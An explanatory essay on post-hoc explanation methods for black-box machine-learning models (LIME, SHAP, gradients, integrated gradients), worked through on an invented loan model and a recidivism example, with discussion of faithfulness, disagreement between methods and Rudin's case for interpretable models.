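# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models: faithfulness, incompleteness and disagreement

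## How a black-box model is explained after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced by a separate procedure, of the output of a machine-learning model that has already been trained. It is usually a list of the inputs that mattered, with a number beside each. Automated systems now help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe explanations of single decisions as the most prominent way to find out why a system decided as it did.

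A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. It takes in features, which are measured properties of a case (an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel, the presence of a word), and returns an output, or prediction, which may be a score, a probability or a category. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the known results of the past cases as closely as possible. It does not require the finished function to be readable by a person.

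A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says this can happen because the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. Either reason is enough on its own, since a secret model can be quite simple and a published one can have millions of parameters. An interpretable model has a form that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules.

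An explanation may also be global, summarising how a model behaves across all its inputs, or local, explaining a single output. The two can differ, because a feature that has little effect across a bank's customers may determine the outcome of one customer's application.

### A loan model small enough to read

An invented lender scores applicants by this formula, with income and debt in thousands of dollars and "years" for the time in the current job:

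$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 1 \times \text{debt} + 2 \times \text{years}$$

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 40. The average applicant earns 50, owes 15 and has held the same job for 6 years, and so scores 42. One applicant earns 60, owes 25 and has been in her job for 3 years. She scores 31, so the lender refuses her.

A simple linear model can be explained without special software, so it is a good test of an explanation method. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) argue in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that if a method cannot explain such a model, there is little reason to trust it on a deep neural network.

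### Surrogate models and LIME

The most direct approach is to build a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the black box. To make a global surrogate, an analyst feeds many inputs to the black box, records its outputs, and trains a small decision tree or a linear formula to reproduce those outputs rather than the real-world results the black box was trained to predict. The analyst then measures how often the two models give the same output on new cases. This rate is the surrogate's output agreement, which many papers call fidelity.

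A small surrogate of a complicated model will fit badly somewhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, settled for a good fit near the case at hand. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), first redescribes the case as a set of pieces that are either on or off, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of altered copies by switching pieces off at random and runs each copy through the black box. Copies close to the original get more weight. Finally LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the black box $f$ by making this sum as small as it can, while keeping the number of pieces in $g$ low:

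$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original case, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the copy's on/off description, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. LIME only needs to query the black box, so it works on secret models as well as complicated ones, provided the owner allows queries.

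Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure. But LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of pieces of the input that are switched on or off. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of image patches cannot show that it relies on the sepia tone.

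LIME's default code works differently for tables of numbers. It divides each feature into four bins holding equal shares of the data, then draws each feature of a synthetic case independently, which removes any correlation between features. A piece is "on" when the synthetic case falls into the same bin as the real one. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the model is linear, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature. It follows from their formulas that the LIME coefficient equals the model's coefficient times (the feature's average value inside the applicant's bin minus its average outside).

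Suppose synthetic applicants in the refused woman's income bin earn 56 on average and the others earn 48. LIME's coefficient for income is then 0.5 × 8, or +4. If the averages are 24 and 12 for debt, and 3 and 7 for years, their coefficients are −12 and −8. Another applicant in the same three bins would get the same explanation, even if her exact figures were different. A version of LIME without bins adds small random noise to the features. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) point out in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that this version returns the weights themselves when the model is linear.

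### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's output is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME weights its samples by a rule that was chosen by judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaces that rule with a principled one from game theory, based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the paper's method, SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

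The calculation starts from the model's average output, which is the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. It reveals her features one at a time and notes how far the expected output moves at each step. It does this for every possible order of the features and averages the movements. In symbols, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

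where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Averaging over the orders matters when features interact. Suppose a lender adds 12 points for having both a high income and low debt, and nothing for having just one of them. If we start with an applicant who has neither and add the features one at a time, the score rises by 12 when the second feature is added, whichever it is. Each feature therefore contributes 0 in one order and 12 in the other, for an average of 6.

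The linear loan model has no interactions, so if its features are also independent of one another, the formula reduces to each feature's weight times its difference from the average. Income contributes 0.5 × (60 − 50) = +5, debt contributes −1 × (25 − 15) = −10, and years contribute 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. These add up to −11, the difference between the score of 31 and the average of 42.

Under the sum property, the attributions add up exactly to the output minus its reference value. The reference value comes from the baseline, which is the input (or distribution of inputs) that the case is compared with. Here the baseline is the population of applicants. Lundberg and Lee proved that once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with the sum property and two further conditions: a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes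 so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem leaves the choice of $v$ open. Of the two common versions, conditional Shapley values keep the correlations between features and interventional ones break them.

The number of subsets to evaluate doubles with each added feature and exceeds a million at 20 features. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose shortcut, fits a LIME-style regression to a sample of subsets, with the weights changed so that fitting all the subsets would give the exact Shapley values. The new weights favour subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full, whereas LIME's favour only copies close to the original. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of these methods, reports TreeSHAP's interventional form as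 the current default recommendation for tabular data.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

An analyst who has the model itself, not just its outputs, can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through a neural network computes this rate for every feature at once, so the method takes far less computation than LIME or SHAP. For the loan model, the gradient consists of the weights 0.5, −1 and 2.

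With images, software usually draws the result as a heat map over the pixels or regions, a saliency map. (Grad-CAM, a popular variant, takes its gradients at a late layer of the network and colours coarse regions.) Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. *SmoothGrad* (2017) offered a remedy: add random noise to the image, compute the map, repeat $n$ times and average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_k)$$

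with each $\epsilon_k$ a fresh draw of noise. Sarpong and Commey note that, on average, this is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model. The identity breaks if the software takes absolute values before averaging, as some versions do.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. A common way to estimate the contribution is to multiply the gradient by the feature's value. For the refused applicant, gradient times input gives +30 for income, −25 for debt and +6 for years. These sum to 11, the difference between the applicant's score of 31 and the score of 20 for someone with no income, no debt and no job. The sum equals this difference because the model is linear, but for nonlinear models it generally does not.

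Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small case where the gradient fails outright. Take a function of one feature that climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature seems irrelevant, although it is solely responsible for the output being 1 instead of 0. Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, walks in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

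$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature is credited with the full change of 1. The sum property holds for any function smooth enough to integrate, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

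The analyst still has to choose the baseline, and the attributions depend on it. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, evaluated where both equal 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute half of the output to each feature, but with a baseline of (1, 0) they attribute all of it to the second, because only that feature changes. For images, the original suggestion was a black image, but Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or average image.

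Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credit only the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective, but they also argue that integrated gradients are the unique choice under certain axioms. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved versions that hold within a defined class of methods in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

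### One refusal, four columns

The table below compares the results for the refused applicant. It has no column for integrated gradients because they match gradient times input when the baseline is all zeros, and SHAP when the baseline is the average applicant.

| | Gradient or SmoothGrad | Gradient times input | SHAP | LIME (default for tables) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | +30 | +5 | +4 |
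| Debt | −1 | −25 | −10 | −12 |
| Years in job | +2 | +6 | −6 | −8 |
| Point of comparison | a slightly different applicant | an applicant with zeros throughout | the average applicant | applicants outside her bins |

Every entry is one of the model's weights multiplied by something, so a reader can work out the whole table by hand from the formula. But the largest number is for years in the first column, income in the second and debt in the other two. Her three years in the job count in her favour in two columns and against her in the other two. This is an example of disagreement, meaning a conflict between two explanations of the same output over which features matter most, in what order or in which direction. None of the methods is wrong, since three years are better than none but worse than the average of six. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units, because measuring income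 in single dollars would shrink its weight to 0.0005.

Han and colleagues found a similar split in real data when they fitted a linear regression to World Health Organization figures on life expectancy and explained 100 of its predictions. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the regression's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input recovered the weights multiplied by the inputs.

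Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five often unstated choices behind a method: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity each layer must preserve (for methods that pass a score backwards through a network layer by layer). They conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions. Their preferred methods for various kinds of data still include LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, all published in 2016 or 2017. They list no preferred method for large language models and call attribution for these models largely an open problem.

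### What a good explanation would have to be

Output agreement is easy to measure, but a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. Suppose that among the lender's applicants, years in the job rise closely with age, making them a proxy for age (a feature that carries information about another). A surrogate that used age instead of years in the job could reproduce almost every decision, and anyone reading it would conclude that the lender scores people by age, even though the lender's formula doesn't include age.

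The surrogate lacks faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible ones, but they may not match anything the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the combination of plausible and unfaithful may be the worst one for a judge who takes a risk score's explanation at face value.

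Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve, though they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is more productive to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs than to ask whether it is faithful or not. An explanation simplifies, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Their approach seems right, though it leaves open how much faithfulness a court or a hospital should require.

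Even a faithful explanation can be incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something its reader needs. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which can show which part of an image a network uses but not what the network does with it. This kind of incompleteness is unrelated to "completeness", the name many papers give to the sum property. The refused applicant is nine points short of approval. Her SHAP values account for her score exactly, but she cannot tell from them what paying off a thousand dollars would do, because the −10 for debt combines the model's weight on debt with her distance from the average. The gradient lacks the sum property, but it shows that each thousand dollars of debt lowers her score by one point, so paying off nine thousand would get her the loan.

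## Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. Much of the later debate about post-hoc explanation responds to that paper.

Rudin uses "explanation" for a separate model whose job is to reproduce most of what a black box does. With that definition, her argument runs roughly like this:

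1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates it.
2. If the second model were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.
3. So any explanation of a black box that people still need is wrong for some inputs.
4. People who cannot tell when an explanation is wrong cannot trust it, and so cannot trust the black box either.
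5. Even an explanation that gives the right output may rely on different features, or leave out too much to be useful.
6. An interpretable model provides its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.
7. So high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models.

The conclusion also needs a premise about accuracy, because a hospital would have good reason to use a black box that saved more lives. Rudin argues that interpretable models usually lose little or no accuracy, which is an empirical claim. The other steps in the argument don't depend on experiments, and some are weaker than they look.

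### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." The argument is strongest for a global surrogate of a complicated model. If a decision tree that fits on one page gave the same output as a neural network for every possible input, a bank could use the tree instead of the network. The argument also applies to a simple formula that its owner keeps secret, because a perfect copy would disclose the formula.

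But an explanation can be "completely faithful" to a model's outputs or to how the model computes them. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, and they would still agree if 100 were replaced by any other positive whole number. A description of the second program would predict every output of the first but be wrong about how the first produces them. In the same way, a surrogate can match all of a black box's outputs, and so replace it, without explaining how it works.

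Rudin recognizes that a surrogate can rely on different features from the black box, and gives the example of one that relies on race where the black box relies on criminal history. But her claim that a perfect explanation would equal the model requires the explanation to match the model's calculation, and the percentages she then discusses measure only whether the outputs match.

The confusion is widespread. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs, so a method that correctly described one of the programs above as adding and the other as multiplying would fail. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption but do not defend it. The half that says models with the same reasoning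 make the same predictions is safe enough, since a surrogate that approves an applicant whom the black box refuses has not captured the black box's calculation.

An explanation doesn't have to copy the whole model, either. A person could know how much the invented lender subtracts for each thousand dollars of debt without knowing the rest of the formula. Counterfactual explanations are also partial, since they only describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Anyone who can run the lender's model can check that the refused applicant would have got her loan with nine thousand dollars less debt. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that supporters of counterfactual explanations say they cannot be false, because they come from the black box itself. She replies that somebody still has to select which ones to present. The applicant would also have got her loan with 18 thousand dollars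 more income, or with four and a half more years in her job. Selecting among these explanations is a problem, but all of them are true.

Local explanations raise a further difficulty for Rudin's argument. A lender might use one formula for applicants under 30 and another for everyone else. A surrogate fitted around a 45-year-old applicant could recover the second formula exactly, and so be right about all applicants aged 30 or over, but the lender would still need the full model to score the younger ones.

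Jacovi and Goldberg also think that some loss is unavoidable. They appeal to the pigeonhole principle, by which at least two of ten pigeons in nine holes must share a hole. Presumably, a model can reach its outputs in more ways than there are explanations available, so different pieces of reasoning must sometimes share an explanation. They infer that, for some inputs, the explanation will not match the model's reasoning. But a shared explanation need not be false. A bank may refuse one person a loan because of credit-card debt and another because of a mortgage, and "too much debt" is true of both.

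The argument still supports the claim that a simple surrogate for the whole of a complicated model will be wrong for some inputs, which is weaker than "explanations must be wrong". Rudin draws roughly this conclusion a few lines later, when she warns that an explanation can misrepresent the model in parts of the input space.

### What 90% agreement is worth

Rudin then considers a surrogate that agrees with its black box 90% of the time. She argues that because a tenth of its explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box. Actual agreement may be lower than 90%. Sullivan cites a 2019 test by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method only approached 85% agreement, and LIME was often lower.

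Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants and a surrogate that matches the black box's output for 900 of them. The bank can identify the other 100 by running the surrogate on every applicant and comparing the results with the black box's outputs, which it already has. It can then withhold the explanation for those 100 applicants.

For the other 900 applicants, the bank knows only that the outputs match. If the lender refuses nine applicants in ten, a "surrogate" that refuses everybody will reach 90% agreement without using any feature. The two models can also disagree about an applicant even if they weigh her income and debt almost identically. If she scores 40.1 from the black box and 39.9 from the surrogate, she falls on opposite sides of the threshold and counts towards the 10%, though the surrogate may explain her score quite well. The share of correct explanations could therefore be higher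 or lower than 90%. This undermines Rudin's calculation but offers little reassurance to anyone who relies on surrogates, because the bank can check agreement case by case and cannot check reasons in the same way.

The last step, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the black box, does not follow. People can have grounds for trusting a prediction without an explanation of how the model made it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept this for models that have predicted accurately across the population in which people use them.

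Rudin fairly replies that a good record can mislead. She describes a neural network for x-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the medical content. A hospital might not notice the problem until it bought new machines. But Rudin adds that the fault would have been noticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". This is a large concession, because one rough explanation can be enough to reveal that a network is relying on the wrong part of an image, though it would take a great many good ones to show that it never does. Post-hoc explanations may therefore be useful to an engineer looking for faults and still be a poor basis for a judge's confidence in a score.

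### True but too thin

Rudin says that an explanation may leave out so much that it makes no sense, even if the black box is right about the case and the surrogate is right about the black box. She illustrates this with saliency maps that look much the same for a husky and a flute.

This complaint applies even when explanations are true, and it is harder to answer. Omissions can make a true explanation useless, and a higher rate of output agreement won't help. How much an explanation can leave out depends on what its reader wants to do. "Your debt was too high" is enough for an applicant who suspects that a mistake in her employment record cost her the loan, but not for one who wants to know how much to repay.

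Rudin's two practical points are about people who have to work with a score and often know something that is not in the database. A loan officer might know that the refused applicant's employer has promised her a promotion. The officer can see from the formula that the promotion has not been counted yet and that a raise of $18,000 would make up the missing nine points. With a black box, the officer could rerun the model with a higher income, if the owner allowed it, but could not enter a fact for which the model has no input. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, does not account for how serious the current charge is. Judges have to consider that themselves, but many may not know they need to, and a list of the score's five most important inputs would not alert them to the omission.

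The other point is about typing errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and the errors are independent of one another, the share of forms with at least one error is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

or 73%. (Rudin says only that it is more than half.) With three inputs it would be 3%. This is really an argument for short models, since clerks would make just as many mistakes on a published formula with 130 inputs. Many of the mistakes would also leave the decision unchanged. Publication would still help in one way, because a defendant who had the formula and the completed form could redo the sum and find the error. A surrogate doesn't offer that check, and it gives the people responsible for the system a second model to troubleshoot.

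### "Summaries of predictions"

Rudin considers the word "explanation" misleading and would instead call approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends".

This is accurate for LIME and for global surrogates, which describe a black box's outputs. The new names suit a gradient less well, because it comes from the model's internals and is exact at the point where the analyst computes it. They also do not suit a counterfactual, which shows what the model does with one input.

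In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, an earlier draft of the paper, Rudin (2018) admitted that people might misconstrue the new terms as well. In the final version, she leaves out this caution and says only that the new terms would be less misleading. The caution was sensible, because a defendant who reads that high scores "trend" with race will probably still conclude that the model uses race.

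The word "explanation" matters most in law. Rudin observes that European data-protection law is often read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but that it isn't clear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful. A bank can hand over a surrogate's output and call it an explanation. If it called the same output a "summary of predictions", it would find it harder to claim that it had given someone the reasons for a refusal.

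Some legal scholars are harsher than Rudin. In the *Minnesota Law Review*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call the prevailing algorithms "insincere-by-design". They blame the fact that the explanations are post hoc, which they think often leaves the explanations with very little value for legislators. But a gradient that an analyst computes a year after the decision still gives the correct rate of change, so the timing seems to be the wrong thing to blame. A surrogate is a problem because it is a different model from the one it is meant to explain.

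### Explanations as idealisations

Philosophers of science have asked why falsehood should count against an explanation. Physicists, for example, explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which treats particles as if they never interacted. This is an idealisation, or deliberate distortion. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Leaving them out makes this clear, whereas a more accurate equation would obscure it.

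Sullivan's example of a bad idealisation is a model of nitrogen pollution that a Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute modelled nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the institute had to revise the model.

Sullivan discusses a 2022 paper by the philosopher Will Fleisher, who grouped LIME with the gas law because it simplifies the black box, picks out the features that make a difference, and concentrates on one pattern of cause and effect. If Fleisher is right, a surrogate can help people understand a decision even though it computes something different from the black box and sometimes gives a different output. Rudin's premises about imperfect copies could then all be true without her conclusion following.

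Sullivan thinks that Fleisher shows only what such methods aim at, and asks whether they achieve it. She works with an account of idealisation from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a good idealisation distorts only what makes no difference to the result. Two of the tests she derives from it are

$$\textit{map:}\;\; b(x)=e(x)\ \text{for every } x \qquad\qquad \textit{elimination:}\;\; b(X-Y)=b(X)\ \text{for every } Y\subset I_e$$

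where $b$ is the black box, $e$ is the explanation model, $X$ is the set of features in a case and $I_e$ is the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. "Map" is perfect output agreement, with the weakness already described. "Elimination" applies to a single decision, and a method passes if removing the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision as it was.

For the refused applicant, we can remove a feature by replacing it with the average applicant's value. She scores 26 with average income, 37 with average years in her job, and 32 with both, so the lender still refuses her each time. With average debt and her own income and years, she scores 41 and gets the loan. The explanation "The lender refused her because of her debt" therefore passes the test. It is far shorter than the formula and ignores two features that the formula uses, but it is not wrong. "Because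 of her short time in the job" fails because it treats debt as irrelevant.

LIME and SHAP fail the "map" test because they agree imperfectly with black boxes. Sullivan considers a relaxed version that requires agreement with some set probability, but suspects that even 80% is too low for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision and not just the most probable one. That might be enough for debugging. She knew of no experiment that captured "elimination", although Jacovi and Goldberg had described a similar one, in which researchers erase the parts of a text that an explanation ranks lowest and check whether the decision stays the same. She doubts that LIME and SHAP would reliably pass, because other researchers have built models for which both methods hide the most important feature. Few loan applicants also know where LIME breaks down in the way that physicists know where the gas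 law does.

Sullivan's opinion of current methods is thus close to Rudin's, but she rejects Rudin's reason for it. Sullivan's position is better. If explanations fail because they mislabel features that matter, researchers can measure the failure and perhaps repair it, which they could not do if it followed from the definition of an explanation.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) extends the comparison with science to interpretable models, Rudin's alternative to explaining black boxes. It argues that these models are also simplifications, in their case of the real world. Anyone who accepts an interpretable model with some fidelity to the world should therefore accept an explanation with some fidelity to a black box.

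The parallel fails because the applicant wants to know why she was refused. If the lender's formula oversimplifies the world, it will wrongly predict who repays, and the lender can count those mistakes, but the formula is still exactly what determined her refusal. A surrogate can give the wrong reasons for that refusal.

Jacovi and Goldberg have a better objection to Rudin's preference for interpretable models. They warn that someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Researchers once described attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words above others, as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful explanations. The warning has little force against a list of three rules, because a reader can work out the output by following the rules. But Rudin's category ranges from fully transparent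 models to ones with only light constraints, such as a rule that the output must rise when a certain input rises. For lightly constrained models, her premise that the model provides its own faithful explanation is not safe.

Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree also suggests a reply to the 90% argument. If a bank could estimate how likely an explanation was to be faithful for a single applicant, it could rely on some explanations and discard others. They left how to make this estimate as an open problem, so the reply works only in principle.

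### What a faithful account would leave open

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that the debate should focus on interpretability. She argues that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people often want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. There may be other ways to achieve those goals. For example, an auditor who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare its decisions on similar applicants without knowing how it scores them.

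Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. Pedeferri (2021), a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, illustrates the difference by imagining that we ask a person why they gave an answer and hear how their neurons fired. The distinction counts against Rudin's alternative as much as against LIME. The lender's formula shows exactly why the applicant scored 31, but it doesn't justify giving two points for each year in a job. Still, someone has to know about the two points before they can challenge them, and a readable model is hard to improve on for finding faults of this sort. Krishnan grants that she has made no decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

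Oh and Jin ask whether explaining a model can show how the world works, a question Rudin explicitly set aside. Scientists in fields from neuroscience to economics use post-hoc methods in the hope that they can learn this. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not be enough to show it. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts.

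In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest x-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right. An experiment confirmed this: swapping markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers happened to correlate with the diagnosis. That correlation did not hold at new hospitals, and the networks lost about half their performance there. The maps had displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy patches of lung, and it took knowledge of radiology to see that only the cloudy patches were a medical sign.

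Testing at new hospitals will not always expose the problem. Sick patients may lie differently from healthy ones at every hospital, and then a network that uses posture will predict as well as one that uses signs of disease on every set of images researchers can collect. Two models could even give the correct output for every possible input and still compute it differently, like the two programs that both print 5,050. A scientist with a faithful explanation of one of them could not tell from it whether the natural process works by addition or multiplication.

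An interpretable model can make the same mistake, since a short rule about posture would be easy to read and would predict just as well. To find out whether a model relies on posture, Oh and Jin suggest adding signs of disease to an image while keeping the posture fixed, or testing it on images from a ward that x-rays every patient, sick or healthy, in the same position.

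## How a factor the model never reads can get the credit

The surrogate that Rudin imagined, which relies on race where the black box relies on criminal history, could easily arise. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested after release use age and criminal history but not race. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a surrogate could match such a model fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." (Whether COMPAS uses race is disputed.)

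Suppose that half of a court's defendants are black and half are white, and that 60% of the black defendants and 20% of the white defendants have many prior arrests. A model outputs 1, meaning "will be arrested", for everyone with many prior arrests and 0 for everyone else. It has no access to race.

A surrogate that reads only race does best by outputting 1 for every black defendant and 0 for every white one. It agrees with the model for 60% of the first group and 80% of the second:

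$$0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 0.8=0.7$$

Outputting 0 for everybody would already agree with the model for 60% of defendants. But if 90% of black defendants and 10% of white defendants had many priors, the race rule would reach 90% agreement, the figure in Rudin's argument, even though the model still wouldn't use race. The rule would disagree with the model on black defendants with few priors and white defendants with many. An analyst who checked those cases would see that the model's output follows defendants' records.

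One version of Shapley values gives race some of the credit even though it can draw on both race and priors. The problem therefore doesn't arise only because the analyst gave the surrogate race and withheld the priors.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

The Shapley formula needs $v(S)$, the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Since a model cannot usually run with blanks in its input, the software has to fill in the missing features. Conditional Shapley values fill them in from people who share the known features, and interventional values fill them in from the whole population:

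$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the person's known features and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones, drawn at random. (Some papers call the two versions "observational" and "marginal", or "on-manifold" and "off-manifold".) For a black defendant with many priors, the expected outputs are:

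| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Race | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Priors | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When neither race nor priors are known, the best guess is the average output, 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The versions differ only when race is known and priors are not. For a black defendant, the conditional version draws the priors from black defendants, 60% of whom have many priors. The interventional version sets race to "black" but draws the priors from all defendants, 40% of whom have many.

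With two features there are two orders in which to reveal them, and each feature's value is the average of its two steps. The conditional values are

$$\phi_{\text{priors}}=\tfrac12(1-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.5\qquad \phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12(0.6-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.1$$

and the interventional values are

$$\phi_{\text{priors}}=\tfrac12(1-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-0.4)=0.6\qquad \phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12(0.4-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

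Each pair adds up to 0.6, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.4, so we can't use the sum property to choose between them.

For a white defendant with many priors, the conditional values are 0.7 for priors and −0.1 for race, because the expected output given only his race is 0.2. The model treats the two men identically, but they get different explanations. The black defendant would be wrong to conclude that the model added 0.1 to his score for being black. The 0.1 reflects the fact that knowing a defendant is black raises the expected output from 0.4 to 0.6. That increase depends on both the defendants and the model, so it can't be worked out from the model's formula alone.

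### Zero for an unused feature

The dummy axiom requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the model does not use. In symbols, if

$$f(x_i,x_{\text{rest}})=f(x_i',x_{\text{rest}})$$

for every two values $x_i$ and $x_i'$ and every setting of the other features, then $\phi_i=0$. Interventional values always satisfy this axiom. Conditional values can break it, as the credit for race has just shown.

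Race can get credit even though Shapley's original theorem has a dummy axiom of its own, because, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, that axiom applies to the value function $v$ rather than the model $f$. It requires zero credit only for a player who adds nothing to any team. Under the conditional $v$, adding race to the empty team raises the expected output by 0.2, so the axiom lets race have credit. In the paper's diabetes example, a linear model left seven of its ten variables unused. Shapley values that fill in missing features from a fixed baseline gave all seven zero, but conditional values did not.

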